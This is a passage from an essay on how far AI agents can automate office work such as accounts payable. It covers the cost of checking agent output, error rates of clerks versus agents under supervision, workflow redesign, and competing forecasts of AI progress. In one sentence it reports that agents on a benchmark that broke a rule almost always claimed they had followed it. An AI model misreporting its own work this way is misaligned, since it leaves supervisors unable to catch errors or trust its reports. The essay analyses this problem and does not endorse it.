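| 12.5% | 60 | 3.3 times |
| 27% | 83 | 2.4 times |
| 50% | 120 | 1.7 times |

For GPT-5 on GDPval, review time is 27% of working time. At that rate, checking would more than double the human hours and halve the gain. These figures exclude the time needed to fix bad work.

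A firm can benefit a great deal from AI long before it can run without people. A gain of 2.4 times would be very large for most firms. It could let two or three clerks do the work of five, or give all five time to pursue early-payment discounts that the firm had been missing.

The automated share could also rise above 80%. If better models took over half of the remaining 40 hours, the limit would double to ten times, and at 99% it would be a hundred times. Checking would then be the main constraint. With 99% of the hours automated and checking at 27%, the gain would be only 3.6 times. To gain much more, the firm would need work that can be checked automatically, such as by comparing a rewritten program with the original, or an agent it trusted enough to check only occasionally.

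Similar reasoning applies to whole economies. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth will speed up greatly only after machines take over the vast majority of weak links. In the model of Jones and Tonetti, automation accelerates growth, but by 2040 output is only 4% higher than it would have been without the acceleration.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) objects that Jones assumes a fixed set of tasks and underrates how general AI will be. It forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. The objection is fair. Past machines left weak links partly because each could do only a few kinds of task, while a model that gets better at many tasks at once may remove several weak links together. Whether it will depends on how far ability at one task carries over to others, which the correlations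 leave open.

A single firm, unlike a whole economy, can outsource the work it can't automate. A company might use AI agents for everything except disputes and pay an outside agency to handle those. It would employ no payables clerks, but people at the agency would still be handling disputes.

### People make mistakes too

The discussion so far has compared agents with perfect work, but a firm's staff also misread rules, forget to follow up and pay invoices twice. If an agent makes fewer mistakes than the clerk it replaces, it seems unreasonable to reject it for making any.

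A pass rate of 70% doesn't by itself prove that an agent isn't ready, because human workers fail at some tasks too. In the MIT FutureTech study, about half of the models' answers reached the quality of an average worker. A real worker wouldn't reach it every time either, since a good deal of ordinary work is below average. Nobody has published scores for human employees on most of the office benchmarks, so the most important comparison is missing.

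A fair comparison between a clerk and an agent includes the supervisors and controls around each. Suppose a clerk gets 2% of invoices wrong and a supervisor catches 80% of those mistakes, so 0.4% of invoices go out wrong. An agent gets only 1% wrong, but its mistakes look plausible and it reports that everything is in order, so the supervisor catches only half of them. Then 0.5% of invoices go out wrong, which leaves the firm slightly worse off even though the agent makes half as many mistakes as the clerk. If the firm adds software that blocks 90% of the agent's mistakes before the supervisor sees them, the rate falls to 0.05%.

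These numbers are invented to illustrate real problems. On HANDBOOK.md, agents that broke a rule almost always reported that they had followed it. An agent may also repeat the same mistake more consistently than a group of people would. GPT-6 Astra failed many of ThinkingBox's tasks on all twenty attempts. Five clerks who misunderstand a rule probably won't all misunderstand it in the same way, and one of them may notice the mistake.

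Supervisors can make decisions worse as well as better. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who takes an AI's advice without allowing for how much of their information overlaps. For example, a supervisor and an agent might both read an outdated email about a supplier's prices, and the supervisor might take their agreement as confirmation. In the model, once the AI is good enough, it makes better decisions alone than the person does with or without its help. How good it has to be depends on how badly the person misjudges the overlap.

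This theoretical result doesn't show that any current agent has reached the threshold, but it weakens the common assumption that keeping a person in the process is always safer. A supervisor who only rereads the agent's summary may add very little compared with one who checks the delivery note independently.

### Rebuilding the work around the model

A firm's tasks were designed for people, and the firm can change them. At an OpenAI forum event about mathematics, one speaker compared using AI in today's workflows to driving cars on roads built for horses. Cities later changed to suit cars, and the speaker expected people to create new workflows to suit AI. According to *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, some warehouses abroad already run around the clock with very few workers because their owners designed them for machines from the start.

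A payables department could do something similar. It could require suppliers to send invoices in a standard electronic form with the order number filled in, and return any that lacked one. It could also agree on fixed delivery charges to prevent disputes over them. Each change would remove a task that is hard for an agent, without requiring a better model.

The order of the steps also affects how much time AI saves. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes a job as a sequence of steps, in which AI can carry out several neighbouring steps as a chain. Suppose an agent reads an invoice, a person confirms the delivery, the agent matches the documents, a person approves an exception, and the agent enters the result. If somebody checks each of the agent's three steps for four minutes, the checking takes twelve minutes. If the firm moves the human steps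 to the beginning, the agent can do its three steps in a row, and somebody can check the final result in four minutes. The firm may even benefit from giving the agent a step that a person does slightly better, if that keeps the chain unbroken.

In a study of how people use AI, Demirer and colleagues find that the steps AI does tend to be adjacent, and that AI does less of a job when the steps it could do are scattered. A firm that only counted suitable tasks would therefore overestimate what an agent could take over in its present workflow, and might underestimate what the agent could do in a new one.

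But redesigning the work can cause problems, some of them for people outside the firm. A small supplier may not have software that produces the standard form, and a customer with an unusual problem may find that no procedure covers it. Klarna's managers had to recruit people again after putting too much weight on cost. Longer chains of steps also let an early mistake affect more of the work before anybody looks at it. And somebody has to work out the new process, get the warehouse to agree to it and decide what to do when it fails. Models have had little testing on this kind of open-ended work.

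Redesigning work to suit models is probably the strongest reason to expect a great deal of automation even if models keep some of their present weaknesses. But if a firm has to redesign its work before a model can do it, the model's success at coding didn't show that it could run the firm as it was.

### Whether it will happen later

Even if today's results don't imply that models can do a task, models may be able to do it in five years. A sceptic in 2023 could correctly have said that writing fluent text didn't imply being able to prove hard theorems, but would have been wrong to predict that models would never prove any.

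Patel treats the two claims separately. He thinks current models are worse than people at almost everything, which seems too strong for self-contained text tasks but reasonable for whole jobs. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, at least most of a decade away. In November he moved that estimate up to 2030 and said he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years.

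Patel changed his mind because of mathematics, where models went from failing at school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. He thinks AI research suits them even better, because a laboratory can measure whether a new training method works without a theory of why. He also points to signs that the process has begun. METR concluded that Anthropic was making progress on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of its own use of AI. Anthropic says Claude was leading more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work by August, up from under 1% in February. In his reply to critics, Patel predicts that such research will produce as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

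Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects full automation to take longer, with a median date of 2040. In their November discussion, Patel reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an explosion in AI progress will produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance of such an explosion at more than 50%.

Erdil mainly doubts the feedback loop behind faster forecasts, in which better AI finds ways to get more out of the same computers and data, which produces still better AI, over many rounds. He thinks the evidence for this loop is too weak to make it likely in the next three years. A 2025 episode of the podcast with Erdil and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, gives another reason for caution by comparing AI with the Industrial Revolution, which needed changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities as well as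 more horsepower. The full effect of very capable models might likewise come only after the rest of the economy changes.

The two forecasts describe slightly different events. Patel is predicting what AI will be able to do, while full automation also requires firms to adopt it, and a payables department could be automated years before every other job. But the gap between 2030 and 2040 comes mostly from the disagreement about feedback. Neither forecast depends on GPT-6 or Claude being able to run a firm today, and both imply that people will lose most of their advantage at work within about fourteen years. This is relevant to someone choosing a career in accounts payable, but it hardly affects a manager's decision about who should release Friday's payments.
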